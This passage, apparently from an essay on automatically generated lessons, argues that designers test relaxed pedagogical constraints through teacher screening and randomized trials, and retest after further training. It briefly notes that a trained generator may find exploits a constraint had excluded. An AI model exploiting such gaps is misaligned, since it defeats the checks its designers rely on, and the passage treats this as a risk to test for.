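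This evidence won't accumulate by itself, because a generator that obeys a constraint never produces the artifacts that could show the constraint is wrong. Designers have to test some of those artifacts deliberately. They could lower the minimum demand from 0.4 to 0.3, have teachers screen the new lessons, and randomly assign people to lessons made under the old or the new limit. By the earlier calculation, showing that the new lessons are about as good would take around 275 people per group. If people who used the new lessons do about as well on a delayed test, the lower limit can stay. The designers then have to test again after training the generator further, since it may find exploits that the old limit excluded.

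Rules about a lesson's order, difficulty, length or style need this treatment because they depend on a theory of how people learn. Designers should start with the rules that exclude the most lessons rated highly by several different learner models. There is little reason to relax a rule that a lesson's mathematics must be correct, since it doesn't depend on such a theory.
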